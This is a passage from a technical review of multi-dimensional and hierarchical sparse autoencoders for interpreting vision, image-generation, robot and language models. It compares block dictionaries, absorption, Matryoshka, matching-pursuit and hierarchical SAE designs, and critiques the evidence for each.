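To measure how many of a block's dimensions are used, Fel and colleagues mainly report the stable rank of its coefficients. For a block of 16 dimensions, this is 1 if the coefficients vary along a single line and 16 if they vary equally in all directions. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even in blocks of 16. They conclude that the model's features are about three-dimensional on average, which they find unsurprising because photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world.

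The number of dimensions a block appears to use depends on the measure. Stable rank divides the total variation by the variation along the strongest direction, so a block with one strong direction and many weaker ones gets a low value. Fel and colleagues also computed the effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight. For Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16, it was roughly 60 to 66% of the allotted dimensions, or about ten. For Group Lasso blocks, it was about 17%, or fewer than three, because shrinkage concentrates each block on a few directions.

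Neither measure distinguishes a three-dimensional concept from three unrelated one-dimensional features in the same block, because both can produce a stable rank of 3. The measurements are therefore evidence of how many dimensions each block uses, but they reflect the dimension of concepts only if each block holds one concept.

### One block for every orientation of a curve

Description length and stable rank use only the activations and the dictionary. Fel and colleagues also ran tests using information that was not in the training objective, starting with the angles of curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

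Cammarata and colleagues had found a family of neurons in this network's early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. These neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and Liv Gorton later found SAE atoms that fill most of the gaps. Each atom still covers only a narrow range, as one would expect from tiling.

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with 16-dimensional blocks and showed the network artificial curves at every orientation from 0° to 360°. One block stayed active throughout. They then split its contribution m(θ) into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times in a full turn:

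m(θ) = average + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + c_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

where a_ω and c_ω are vectors. The first three modes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. The mode with ω = 1 distinguishes all orientations. The mode with ω = 2 has the same value after half a turn, which Fel and colleagues connect with neurons that respond to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. The mode with ω = 3 repeats every 120°.

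Any response can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so Fel and colleagues compared these figures with a null model. They kept only the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total energy, and passed the result through the block. The modes with ω = 2 and ω = 3 then held 0.04% each, compared with 18% and 12% in the real data. The network's raw response contains these modes in even larger shares (26% and 17%), so the block did not create them.

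But this null model is easy to beat because its noise is independent at each angle, which spreads its energy over hundreds of modes. A more natural alternative is a ring of neurons with identical smooth tuning curves, each centred on a different angle, and its response is also concentrated in the first few modes. The Fourier result therefore rules out independent noise, but it doesn't show whether the network's unit is a single curve manifold or a family of separately tuned neurons.

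The orderly loops inside the block are weak evidence too. While a Grassmannian block stays active, its coefficients are a linear function of the activation, and almost any linear map takes a smooth closed path to another smooth closed path. It is more informative that the same block was among those selected at every orientation, since the objective included nothing about curves or angles. One would expect this if the network's curve responses lie mostly in one subspace.

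The block also shows that the subspace assumption can require several dimensions for a single quantity. Each Fourier mode of orientation generally takes up a plane, so three modes need six dimensions. A block of three atoms could not have held 89% of the variance in this case.

### Classes and lighting in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues tested blocks in DINOv3 using the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each class, they found the single block that detected it best, measured by F1. Blocks scored higher than single SAE atoms at every sparsity, and larger blocks scored higher still. The comparison favours blocks, though, because the researchers used the labels to fit a direction within each block's subspace, whereas an SAE atom has only one direction.

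They also found that maps of where a block is active in an image are smoother than those for SAE atoms. With 64 active units, maps for blocks of four were about five times smoother. Some of this difference may arise because the length of a block, like the response of a complex cell in topographic ICA, can stay constant while the coefficients inside it change, so it will often vary less from patch to patch than a single coefficient does.

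Fel and colleagues checked the blocks most directly against known properties of a scene by varying the lighting. They rendered twelve 3D objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, and moved an artificial sun around and above them. They then ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve objects. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object especially closely, and another followed the amount of cast shadow. The length of the sunlight block followed the true brightness as the sun circled the object, at every height from 15° to 90°. Both blocks were active on every object, so they evidently track something other than the object's identity.

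The renderer's settings are a good standard because they are independent of the dictionary. But Fel and colleagues used the same settings and the same models to pick the blocks, so part of the match may be due to chance. Testing the chosen blocks on new objects would remove this doubt. It is also unclear how much the result depends on using blocks, because the brightness graph uses only a block's length, a single number like the coefficient of an SAE atom. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to split lighting into many atoms, one for each region and intensity, but they did not run the same search on an SAE.

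They illustrate other selected blocks with galleries of images, such as a block that runs from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Chang and Krutsylo examined all the blocks in small DINOv3 dictionaries of 75 Vanilla blocks each. They showed an AI reviewer pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block, without telling it which method had produced the block. It found a specific shared meaning, such as an object type or a material, in 59.9% of the pairs. The figure was 93.4% for their own method, which uses outlines of labelled objects during training. The galleries probably overstate how coherent a typical block is, although larger dictionaries may do better because each block has less to cover.

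### Steering an image generator

To test whether a network uses the contents of a block, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary on Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text in a series of steps. They found a block for pretzels and asked the model for a picture of a pretzel. For four of the steps, they held the block at a value taken from activations the model had produced. Different values gave pretzels that were twisted, braided or knotted in different ways.

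Fel and colleagues also fitted a grid to the activations in each of the blocks for hats, men and cups of coffee, and generated one image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images. The angle of a hat's brim, for example, changed gradually across the grid. The grid's two axes had no clear meanings. Fel and colleagues added the grid after training, so it maps a block's contents but does not show that SDXL itself arranges them on a two-dimensional surface.

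The images show that changing the block changes what SDXL draws while staying within the concept. Fel and colleagues published the images without scores, so it is hard to say how reliable the effect is. They write that isolated SAE directions fail to capture this variation, but report no trial of steering SDXL with a similar number of SAE atoms. Without that comparison, the images can't show that the block is a better unit than its parts.

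### Matched tests in robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes some of the missing comparisons. It applies Vanilla blocks of three atoms to models that turn camera images, an instruction and a robot's state into movements. The SAE baseline had one atom per block and used the same training program and 52 million activations.

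In the main steering test, the instruction named one of two objects on a table, and the researchers edited features inside the model to make the robot reach for the other. They used an automated search to choose a small set of features on some scenes, then tested that set on new scenes. They measured success by comparing the effect of these edits with the effect of replacing the original activations with those from a run in which the instruction named the other object.

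| Activations edited | Blocks used | Share of effect, blocks | SAE atoms used | Share of effect, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Patches of the camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token from which the model reads the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The results do not show a general advantage for blocks. Blocks needed fewer features than the SAE for the noun and the image, but each block has three coefficients. The noun took about 6.5 coefficients with blocks and 3.5 with SAE atoms, and the image took about 61 with blocks and 36 with SAE atoms. The SAE was also clearly more effective on the image patches.

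Blocks did perform better in a second test. The researchers kept the edit to the noun in place while the robot carried out the whole task of picking up an object and putting it in a basket. Over 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the robot completed the task with the substituted object in 93.3% of trials when they edited blocks and in 75.0% when they edited SAE atoms. The block edits again involved more coefficients, about seven on average compared with 2.5, so the size of the edit may explain part of the difference. Still, neither dictionary's training objective included the robot's behaviour, and both dictionaries were trained on the same data with the same program.

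The blocks also used more dimensions than those in DINOv3. With 16 dimensions available to each block, the average stable rank was about 5.3. Fel and colleagues' figure of about three dimensions may therefore be specific to DINOv3 rather than typical of vision models.

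## Do the blocks match the features?

A block can help reconstruct activations accurately without corresponding to one feature. It may contain only part of a feature, with the rest in another block, or several unrelated features. Researchers have checked for this using artificial activations built from known features, and labels that describe what a text or image contains.

### Trained blocks and regrouped atoms

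Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated Fel and colleagues' 128-factor test, in which each activation is the sum of four features drawn from a known set of lines and curved shapes. The features occur independently in one version of the data, and some tend to occur together in another.

They trained only the Grassmannian design and gave it favourable settings, with 256 blocks of three atoms and four blocks active at a time. That is two blocks per feature, and three atoms are enough for the widest feature. They also trained an SAE with the same number of parameters, then used two post hoc methods to group its atoms by when they were active. The table shows the average share of a feature's variance (R²) that the best-matching atom, group or block reconstructed.

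| Dictionary | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Single atoms score low partly because one atom can explain at most half of the variance of a circle and a third of the variance of a sphere, however good the SAE is. Grouped atoms are a fairer comparison. On independent features, the better grouping method closed about 70% of the gap between single atoms and blocks.

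The post hoc methods did worse on correlated features because they grouped features that occur together as if they were parts of one feature. Correlation did not affect the blocks. This is some evidence that training does not merge features just because they often appear together, since a block that had merged two correlated features would often reconstruct both at once and score worse on each.

The blocks still scored well below the 0.93 to 0.97 Fel and colleagues reported for their three designs at the best settings they found. Chang and Krutsylo also rebuilt the test, using blocks of four atoms, and got 0.97 for Vanilla, 0.93 for Group Lasso and 0.87 for Grassmannian blocks. So some of the failures Jerpelea and Ananthram found may be specific to the Grassmannian design.

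### Features that split across two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries on the same data, changing only the random seed. A single block almost always recovered a line, a sphere, a helix or a torus. The other shapes each fitted into one block in some runs but not in others. Some features needed one block to reach an R² of 0.8, others needed two, and the rest did not reach it even with eight. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run.

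Changing the number of blocks did not stop features from splitting across them, whether there were 128 blocks, one for each feature, or 512. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made the problem worse, and no feature fitted into a single block.

The two blocks that share a feature usually end up nearly perpendicular. Each covers different directions of variation, rather than tiling the feature as SAE atoms do. For a helix, one block might follow the turns and the other the rise. Either block alone could look like a complete and sensible feature.

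Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces became more alike, reaching about twice the overlap of random blocks, and then moved apart. The researchers think the blocks separate because each learns only from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, dropping either would raise the error, so training keeps both.

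They say they don't fully understand this. Two blocks that each represent half of a feature reconstruct it best when both are active, but with four features and four active blocks, using two blocks for one feature leaves only two for the other three. The paired blocks were active together only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

The same problem seems to occur in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block dictionaries on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the expected effect on labelled images.

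### Tournament Top-K

To discourage splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the rule that selects the active blocks. For each sample, their Tournament Top-K rule works as follows:

1. Sort the blocks by length and accept the longest.
2. Consider the next block. If its overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, skip it and credit the accepted block with a win. Otherwise accept it.
3. Repeat until k blocks have been accepted.
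4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other whenever they meet again.

When two blocks each hold half of a feature, the rule lets only one of them be active on any one sample, so that block has to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Each block is active on some samples, so both gradually learn the whole feature. Their overlap then rises past 0.5, and the rule retires one of them. Two blocks that overlap early in training but belong to different features aren't pushed to converge this way, so they drift apart and stop competing. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because before that the two cases look the same.

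On the correlated data, the share of manifolds that the dictionary recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (The 0.77 here is a share of manifolds and matches the average R² in the table only by coincidence.)

However, the rule adds the assumption that distinct features share few directions. This suits the artificial features, which lie in randomly chosen subspaces. If a network represented dogs and wolves in overlapping subspaces, the rule might treat them as one split feature and suppress a block that it should keep. All published results for the rule come from artificial data, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

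### Features that share a block

The opposite error occurs when one block represents several features. In the artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight lines in a single block of three atoms. One remedy is to provide blocks of different sizes so that each feature can occupy one that fits. They tried 128 blocks of one atom, 38 of two and 90 of three.

Training did not sort the features into blocks of the right size. Under the ordinary rule, three-atom blocks were usually longer and were selected most often, so lines ended up in blocks that were too wide. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size caused too many one-atom blocks to be selected. Two further schemes also failed. The researchers calculated that a correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training could not reach it, because moving a feature that has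 settled in one block to another raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

Blocks can also merge features from two models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models on the same input. It computes one shared code and uses a separate decoder for each model, which lets researchers look for features that both models have or that only one has.

In an ordinary crosscoder, each atom has a single coefficient that both decoders use. If a feature found only in A shared an atom with an unrelated feature found only in B, the two would have to appear together and at the same strength, so training is unlikely to merge them. A block of three coefficients avoids this problem because decoder A can use the first two for a circle and ignore the third, while decoder B uses only the third for a line. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) then represents a point on A's circle and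 nothing in B, and (0, 0, 2) represents nothing in A and a point on B's line. The features remain independent but take up one block instead of two.

Jerpelea and Ananthram often saw this in artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 features unique to each model. They made it much rarer by using Jiralerspong and Bricken's method, which reserves some blocks for each model by setting the other model's decoder to zero for those blocks.

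The repair also requires the designer to decide how many blocks to reserve. For a crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram used 4,096 shared blocks and reserved 2,048 for each model. They found counterparts in the crosscoder for 82% of the blocks in a dictionary trained on DINOv3 alone, and 73% of those counterparts were among the blocks reserved for DINOv3. Yet when they compared separate dictionaries for the two models, blocks private to one model were rare. The reserved blocks may have been used partly because they were available.

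### A theorem about one feature and one block

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that under certain conditions a feature does end up in a single block. Their method, SASA, keeps the longest blocks, as the Vanilla design does, but adds a penalty on each block's use of its directions. If Eₖ and Dₖ are the encoder and decoder of block k, training minimises

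‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where the last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It measures how strongly the block passes on each of its directions and adds up the results, so a block incurs a penalty for every direction it uses. The designer can then make the blocks wide and let the penalty weaken the directions a feature doesn't need.

The theorem concerns activations that contain only one feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. Each block must have at least d atoms, only one block may be active at a time, and λ must lie between 0 and t²/d. Every dictionary that minimises the average objective then uses a single block for almost all inputs, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace.

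A circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1 shows why. If one block represents the whole circle, the minimum of the objective is 0.19. If two blocks divide it, one taking the points nearer the horizontal axis and the other the points nearer the vertical axis, the minimum is about 0.33, because each block must still span the plane and the objective therefore includes the plane's penalty twice. Without the penalty, two blocks that each spanned the plane could share the circle without increasing the objective, so the penalty, rather than the grouping of atoms, keeps the feature in one block.

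The theorem does not cover the conditions under which Jerpelea and Ananthram saw features split. Their samples contained four features at once, and the theorem describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Merging can't occur when the data contains only one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the case of several features to future work because it would require proving that the encoder picks the right blocks.

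In experiments on mixtures of known features, 16-dimensional features took up an average of 1.2 blocks when each block had 16 atoms, and 2.1 when each had eight. A feature with more dimensions than a block has atoms must be split across blocks, so the designer's choice of block size can determine how many units a feature seems to have.

The penalty only partly solves the problem of choosing a width. In another experiment, the features had one to eight dimensions and every block had ten atoms. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the average number of directions a block used from 7.1 to 4.2. For eight-dimensional features, the average was 7.9. Counting directions in this dictionary would therefore overestimate the dimension of simple features.

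### Subspaces in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi then trained SASA on a middle layer of GPT-2, with 4,096 blocks of six atoms and 20 blocks active per token. They compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of atoms and 120 active coefficients, and were trained on the same 300 million tokens. One of their measures was absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. Peng and colleagues saw this happen in their experiments to the atom for words beginning with "a".

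| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, families such as weekdays or colours (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at telling which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions at predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

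The result for first letters depends on the settings. With 60 active coefficients, the best SAE had slightly less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%), and with twice as many atoms and 120 active coefficients, two of the SAEs did better than SASA. SASA had the lowest absorption for families at every setting, but in that test the researchers scored a whole block of six atoms against single SAE atoms, which gives the block more chances to respond.

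A test of family members measures, for instance, whether the units that detect weekdays also reveal which weekday a text mentions. This one allowed either one block or up to six SAE atoms, to make the comparison fairer. With 24 atoms allowed, SASA rose to 94.8% and the best SAE to 86.7%, so the gap fell from 17 points to 8. Much of the information was in the SAE too, but spread over more units.

The written descriptions were less accurate for blocks, probably because one description has to cover several related values. Block 1473, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. It could be a general feature for time or several features sharing the available space.

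In Mistral 7B, one block contained all the months in a ring in calendar order, although the objective does not reward that arrangement. But Dalili and Mahdavi picked out eight blocks that respond to month names, and two of these supplied 67% of the group's activity. In a published SAE, the top 12 of 77 atoms that respond to month names supplied 28% of their group's activity. Month activity was therefore more concentrated in the blocks than in the SAE's atoms, but it was still spread across several blocks.

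The researchers also tested whether the model uses these blocks. When they removed an activation's component in the month block's subspace, the probability that the next word was a month fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. When they added a vector in that subspace to prompts that did not call for a month, the probability rose from 5.6% to 78.7%. Other blocks and random vectors had little effect. Because the test measured the combined probability of all month names, it shows that the block affects whether the model predicts a month, but not whether positions on the ring determine which month it predicts.

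### Guidance from labelled objects

Chang and Krutsylo try to keep features together by telling the dictionary which patches of an image belong to the same object. Their Guided Group Featurizers, or GGF, build on the Vanilla design and use photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The training has three stages:

1. For each category, such as dogs or chairs, the main directions of the patches inside its outlines become the starting atoms of one block.
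2. The dictionary trains for a while on reconstruction alone.
3. Two further objectives reward a category's chosen block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings, and for being active where the object is.

The dictionary needs the outlines only during training. With 75 blocks for 75 categories, GGF produced the 93.4% agreement on meaning mentioned earlier, compared with 59.9% for unguided blocks. Training with similar extra objectives but unguided starting atoms gave only 67.9%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from placing the categories in blocks at the start.

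One would expect a method that rewards recognisable objects to score highly for recognisable meaning. Chang and Krutsylo therefore also withheld half of the categories from guidance and measured how often the best single block detected a withheld category, allowing about 5% false alarms. GGF detected it in 66.1% of the images that contained it, compared with 57.2% for unguided blocks. GGF reached 90.6% when the guidance included these categories, so about a quarter of the benefit carried over to categories without guidance. Like the guided categories, the withheld ones were everyday objects, and the researchers used the withheld categories' labels after training to choose the blocks and set the thresholds.

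It is harder to tell whether guidance makes the blocks match the network's own features better. The best evidence comes from comparing artificial and real data. On artificial data with 128 known features, guidance from the true features raised recovery from 96.8% to 98.2% and slightly improved reconstruction. On DINOv3, with 4,096 blocks, guidance from object outlines lowered the explained variance from 80.4% to 76.9%. If object categories were the natural units of DINOv3's activations, one might expect guidance to improve reconstruction there too. The comparison isn't exact, because the artificial guidance included each feature's precise contribution, which is much more information than an outline provides. Still, the results suggest that GGF moves the blocks toward human categories and somewhat away from the activations' own structure.

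Even the guided blocks contained only part of the information about their objects. On a second set of photographs, a category's chosen block reconstructed 45.8% of the difference between objects and surroundings, while all the blocks together reconstructed 79.8%. Subtracting the chosen block's contribution greatly reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier for the category. Because the researchers trained that classifier themselves, the drop in accuracy shows where the information is but doesn't show how DINOv3 uses it.

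### What a block can stand for

The designer chooses the width of the blocks, their number and how many may be active. No single width was best in these experiments, and a width that suits one kind of feature can break up or merge another. With 12,288 atoms and 30 active coefficients, narrowing SASA's blocks from six atoms to two cut absorption for first letters from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it for families from 7.9% to 19.3%. For families, blocks of eight atoms were best with 120 active coefficients, and blocks of six were best with 240.

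*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* treats the width of a block as an upper limit on the dimension of the feature inside it. This limit holds only if the block contains the whole feature. A feature split across two blocks of three atoms each could span six dimensions, so the average of about three dimensions per block in DINOv3 could understate the dimension of the model's concepts.

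Checking that blocks are distinct from each other also does little to show that they match features. Among SASA's 500 most active blocks in a GPT-2 dictionary, only 0.16% of pairs had closely aligned directions. We would expect such a low rate if every block held its own feature, but also if features were split between blocks, because the two halves of a split feature are nearly perpendicular too.

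By itself, a block is best understood as a set of directions that were efficient to activate together during training, given the designer's settings. To call it a feature, researchers should also find the same subspace when they change the random seed, the width and the number of blocks, and its contents should not regularly be split across separate blocks. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's ten runs, some features failed this test even though the data consisted of separate features that each fitted into one block.

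## Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries for language models

Blocks collect the directions along which one concept varies. Concepts can also be related as general and specific, like "dog" and "corgi". Flat SAEs often represent such pairs poorly because of absorption. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several SAEs that use levels, parent–child links or a different encoder to prevent absorption, and compared them with flat SAEs.

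### Why sparsity silences general features

A network might represent a parent feature, "starts with S", and a child feature, "is the word *short*", as perpendicular unit vectors p and c. The activation would then be p for most words beginning with S and p + c for "short".

A dictionary with the atoms p and c gives "short" the code (1, 1), with an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with the atoms p and (p + c)/√2 gives it the code (0, 1.41), with a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct every word perfectly, so the L1 penalty favors the dictionary with the merged atom, where "starts with S" does not fire on "short". The encoder can easily learn this by scoring the parent as the activation's component along p minus its component along c, which is 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short". TopK training creates the same incentive, since using one atom instead of two leaves room for another atom.

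Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one atom detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". An atom for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main atom's was, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" mainly for the reverse case, in which one parent atom replaces its children.

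Removing the "short" atom reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other atom. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of the atom's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore did use the first-letter information, but the SAE had moved it to an atom where people wouldn't expect it. Anyone using the main atom to detect words that start with S would miss such cases without warning.

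Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with a second, the first feature's atom absorbed the second feature's direction. The other two features were unaffected.

The absorption rate in real SAEs is calculated from the words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. It is the fraction of these words for which the SAE's atoms for that letter are all inactive, removing one other atom has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling, and that atom's direction partly aligns with the probe's. The rate rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases in which several atoms absorb a feature together or the main atom stays weakly active.

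The remedies Chanin and colleagues suggested include hierarchical sparse coding, which uses the tree-structured penalty of Jenatton and colleagues. With equal weights, that penalty is 2.41 for the faithful code (1, 1) and 2.83 for the absorbing code (0, 1.41), so it would favour the faithful one. The newer SAEs use other methods.

### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) first tests its design on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features. Eleven features are at the top level, and three of these have three children each. In the version described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), exactly one top-level feature is active at a time, with a chance of 20% for each of the three parents and 5% for each of the other eight. When a parent is active, each of its children has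 a 20% chance of being active too, and two children never occur together. An input therefore contains 1.36 features on average, but a dictionary that absorbs the parents needs only about one atom per input.

A flat SAE with 20 atoms did absorb them: its parent atoms fell silent whenever a child was active. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the true features almost exactly. It works as follows:

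1. The designer chooses a series of increasing sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 atoms.
2. The encoder computes one sparse code for the whole dictionary.
3. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 atoms alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.
4. Training minimises the sum of all these reconstruction errors.

For sizes m₁ to mₙ, the main part of the loss is

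Σᵢ ‖x − b − (z₁d₁ + … + z_{mᵢ}d_{mᵢ})‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent atom for "starts with S" but not the atom for "short". On the word "short", this dictionary has an error of 1 if the parent atom is active, because only c is missing, and an error of 2 if it is inactive, because p is missing too. Absorption now increases the loss, so the early atoms have to stay general.

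The designer fixes the number of levels, their sizes and the order in which they enter the loss, while training determines which features go into each level. Nothing links an atom to a parent, so the dictionary is ordered from general to specific but is not a tree.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 atoms on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. The flat baseline used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active atoms per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. The table compares the two kinds of SAE at an average of 40 active atoms per token.

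| Measure | Matryoshka | Flat (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Atoms needed to capture one first letter | 1 | 3 |

An AI judge found the atoms of flat and Matryoshka SAEs about equally interpretable. With more active atoms, the language model also predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstruction. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 atoms, absorption and several other scores tended to get worse for flat SAEs but mostly held steady or improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Training a Matryoshka SAE with five levels took about 50% longer.

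The drop in absorption is good evidence, because the objective does not involve letters and a linear probe independently shows that the activations contain the first-letter information. But the advantage did not carry over to a model trained on chess games, where the Matryoshka SAE represented the board state about as well as four flat designs when few atoms were active and somewhat worse when many were.

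### The cost of forcing early atoms to be general

The early levels also introduce an error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that each early level is in effect a narrow SAE, and an SAE with too few atoms tends to mix correlated features. This mixing, called hedging, gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

The 20-feature tree shows how this can happen. If the smallest dictionary has one atom for a parent p and none for its children c₁, c₂ and c₃, the atom that fits best on average is p + 0.2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃), since each child is present a fifth of the time. When c₁ is active, this atom wrongly adds a little of c₂ and c₃, which the atom for c₁ then has to subtract. The atoms of sibling features therefore point partly away from each other. When Costa and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on the tree, they saw such negative correlations between siblings whose true directions were perpendicular.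 Two of the four runs they show for this setting also failed to recover the features properly.

Hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions, so a designer can try to balance them by changing the weight of the early levels. In *Feature Hedging*, a Matryoshka SAE with one inner level recovered a parent and three children almost perfectly at the right weight. With real activations, the true features are unknown, so they can't be used to find that weight. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the full dictionary more weight, its reconstructions worked about as well in the language model as those of a flat SAE, but absorption increased. They also found that ten levels reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but made the reconstructions less useful to the model and the atoms less interpretable.

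To look for actual trees, Bussmann and colleagues used a separate family of flat SAEs of increasing size, trained on a model of children's stories. They linked an atom in one dictionary to an atom in the next larger one if the two had similar activity wherever the more specific atom was active. In one example, an atom for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the larger dictionary had a separate atom for that name. Some atoms had more than one suitable parent, but the researchers kept only the strongest link to make the picture readable. The multiple parents suggest that a strict tree would omit some relations among these features.

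### Choosing one atom at a time

Costa and colleagues change the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder scores all atoms at once, which causes trouble when atoms resemble each other. With the atoms a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), for example, an activation equal to a has a component of 1 along a and 0.6 along b, so b may become active although it isn't needed. Their matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, uses an algorithm from signal processing that avoids this:

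1. Find the atom with the largest component in the activation.
2. Subtract that component from the activation, which leaves a residual.
3. Find the atom with the largest component in the residual, subtract it, and continue.

In the example, subtracting a leaves a residual of zero, so b stays inactive. After every step the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next atom has to account for something that atom did not. Costa and colleagues expect this to suit hierarchies in which parents and children have perpendicular directions but siblings may have similar ones. They cite evidence from Park and colleagues that language models arrange concepts in this way.

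No levels or links are fixed in advance, so any hierarchy has to come from the order in which the encoder selects atoms. That order depends on the atoms' size in the activation, not on how general they are.

On the 20-feature tree, MP-SAE recovered every feature when siblings were perpendicular or had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the correlations only partly, and at 0.9 it did poorly, as did the other SAEs. However, the other SAEs were trained to a sparsity target of 1.36 active features, while MP-SAE could keep adding atoms until it had reconstructed almost all of the input. This removed most of the incentive for absorption, so the lack of a sparsity limit may explain as much of MP-SAE's success as the step-by-step encoder does.

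With a tight limit, matching pursuit could even encourage absorption. In the "short" example, the activation p + c has a component of 1.41 along the merged atom (p + c)/√2 but only 1 along the parent atom. If the merged atom exists, the encoder will choose it, leaving nothing for the parent to explain. Later results on a language model fit this. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 atoms each. MP-SAE had the most accurate reconstructions, but it had clearly more absorption than the flat TopK SAE, and its atoms were less interpretable.

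Costa and colleagues worked mostly with vision models, where MP-SAE explained more variance than flat SAEs at the same sparsity. Their only language tests were on a tiny model trained on children's stories, and they didn't measure absorption or interpretability there. In both the vision and language models, MP-SAE's reconstruction kept improving as it used more atoms than in training, whereas the TopK SAE's got worse. MP-SAE's encoder is slower because each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, and choosing atoms greedily doesn't guarantee the best combination. Costa and colleagues say that they built MP-SAE to study hierarchical features, not as a superior general-purpose SAE, and that it may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts.

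### A small SAE under each atom

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the two levels of a hierarchy directly into the network. They start from another finding by Park and colleagues, that a model represents "corgi" roughly as the direction for "dog" plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing directions for all breeds lie in a small subspace. The hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, copies this arrangement:

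1. A TopK encoder selects 32 top-level atoms.
2. For each selected atom, a learned matrix reduces the activation to four or eight dimensions.
3. A small SAE in that space, with 16 or 64 atoms of its own, selects exactly one child.
4. The decoder adds up the 32 parents and their 32 children.

The loss also includes the error of the top-level reconstruction alone, weighted by 0.1, so that parents have to be useful without their children. Absorption brings little benefit because the limit of 32 counts only parents, so a specific feature can be a child and activate alongside its parent without counting toward the limit.

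Much more of the hierarchy is fixed than in a Matryoshka SAE. There are two levels, every parent has the same number of children, each child has one parent, and one child is always selected. If no child is relevant, the SAE can only give the selected child a small coefficient. Training determines what the parents and children respond to.

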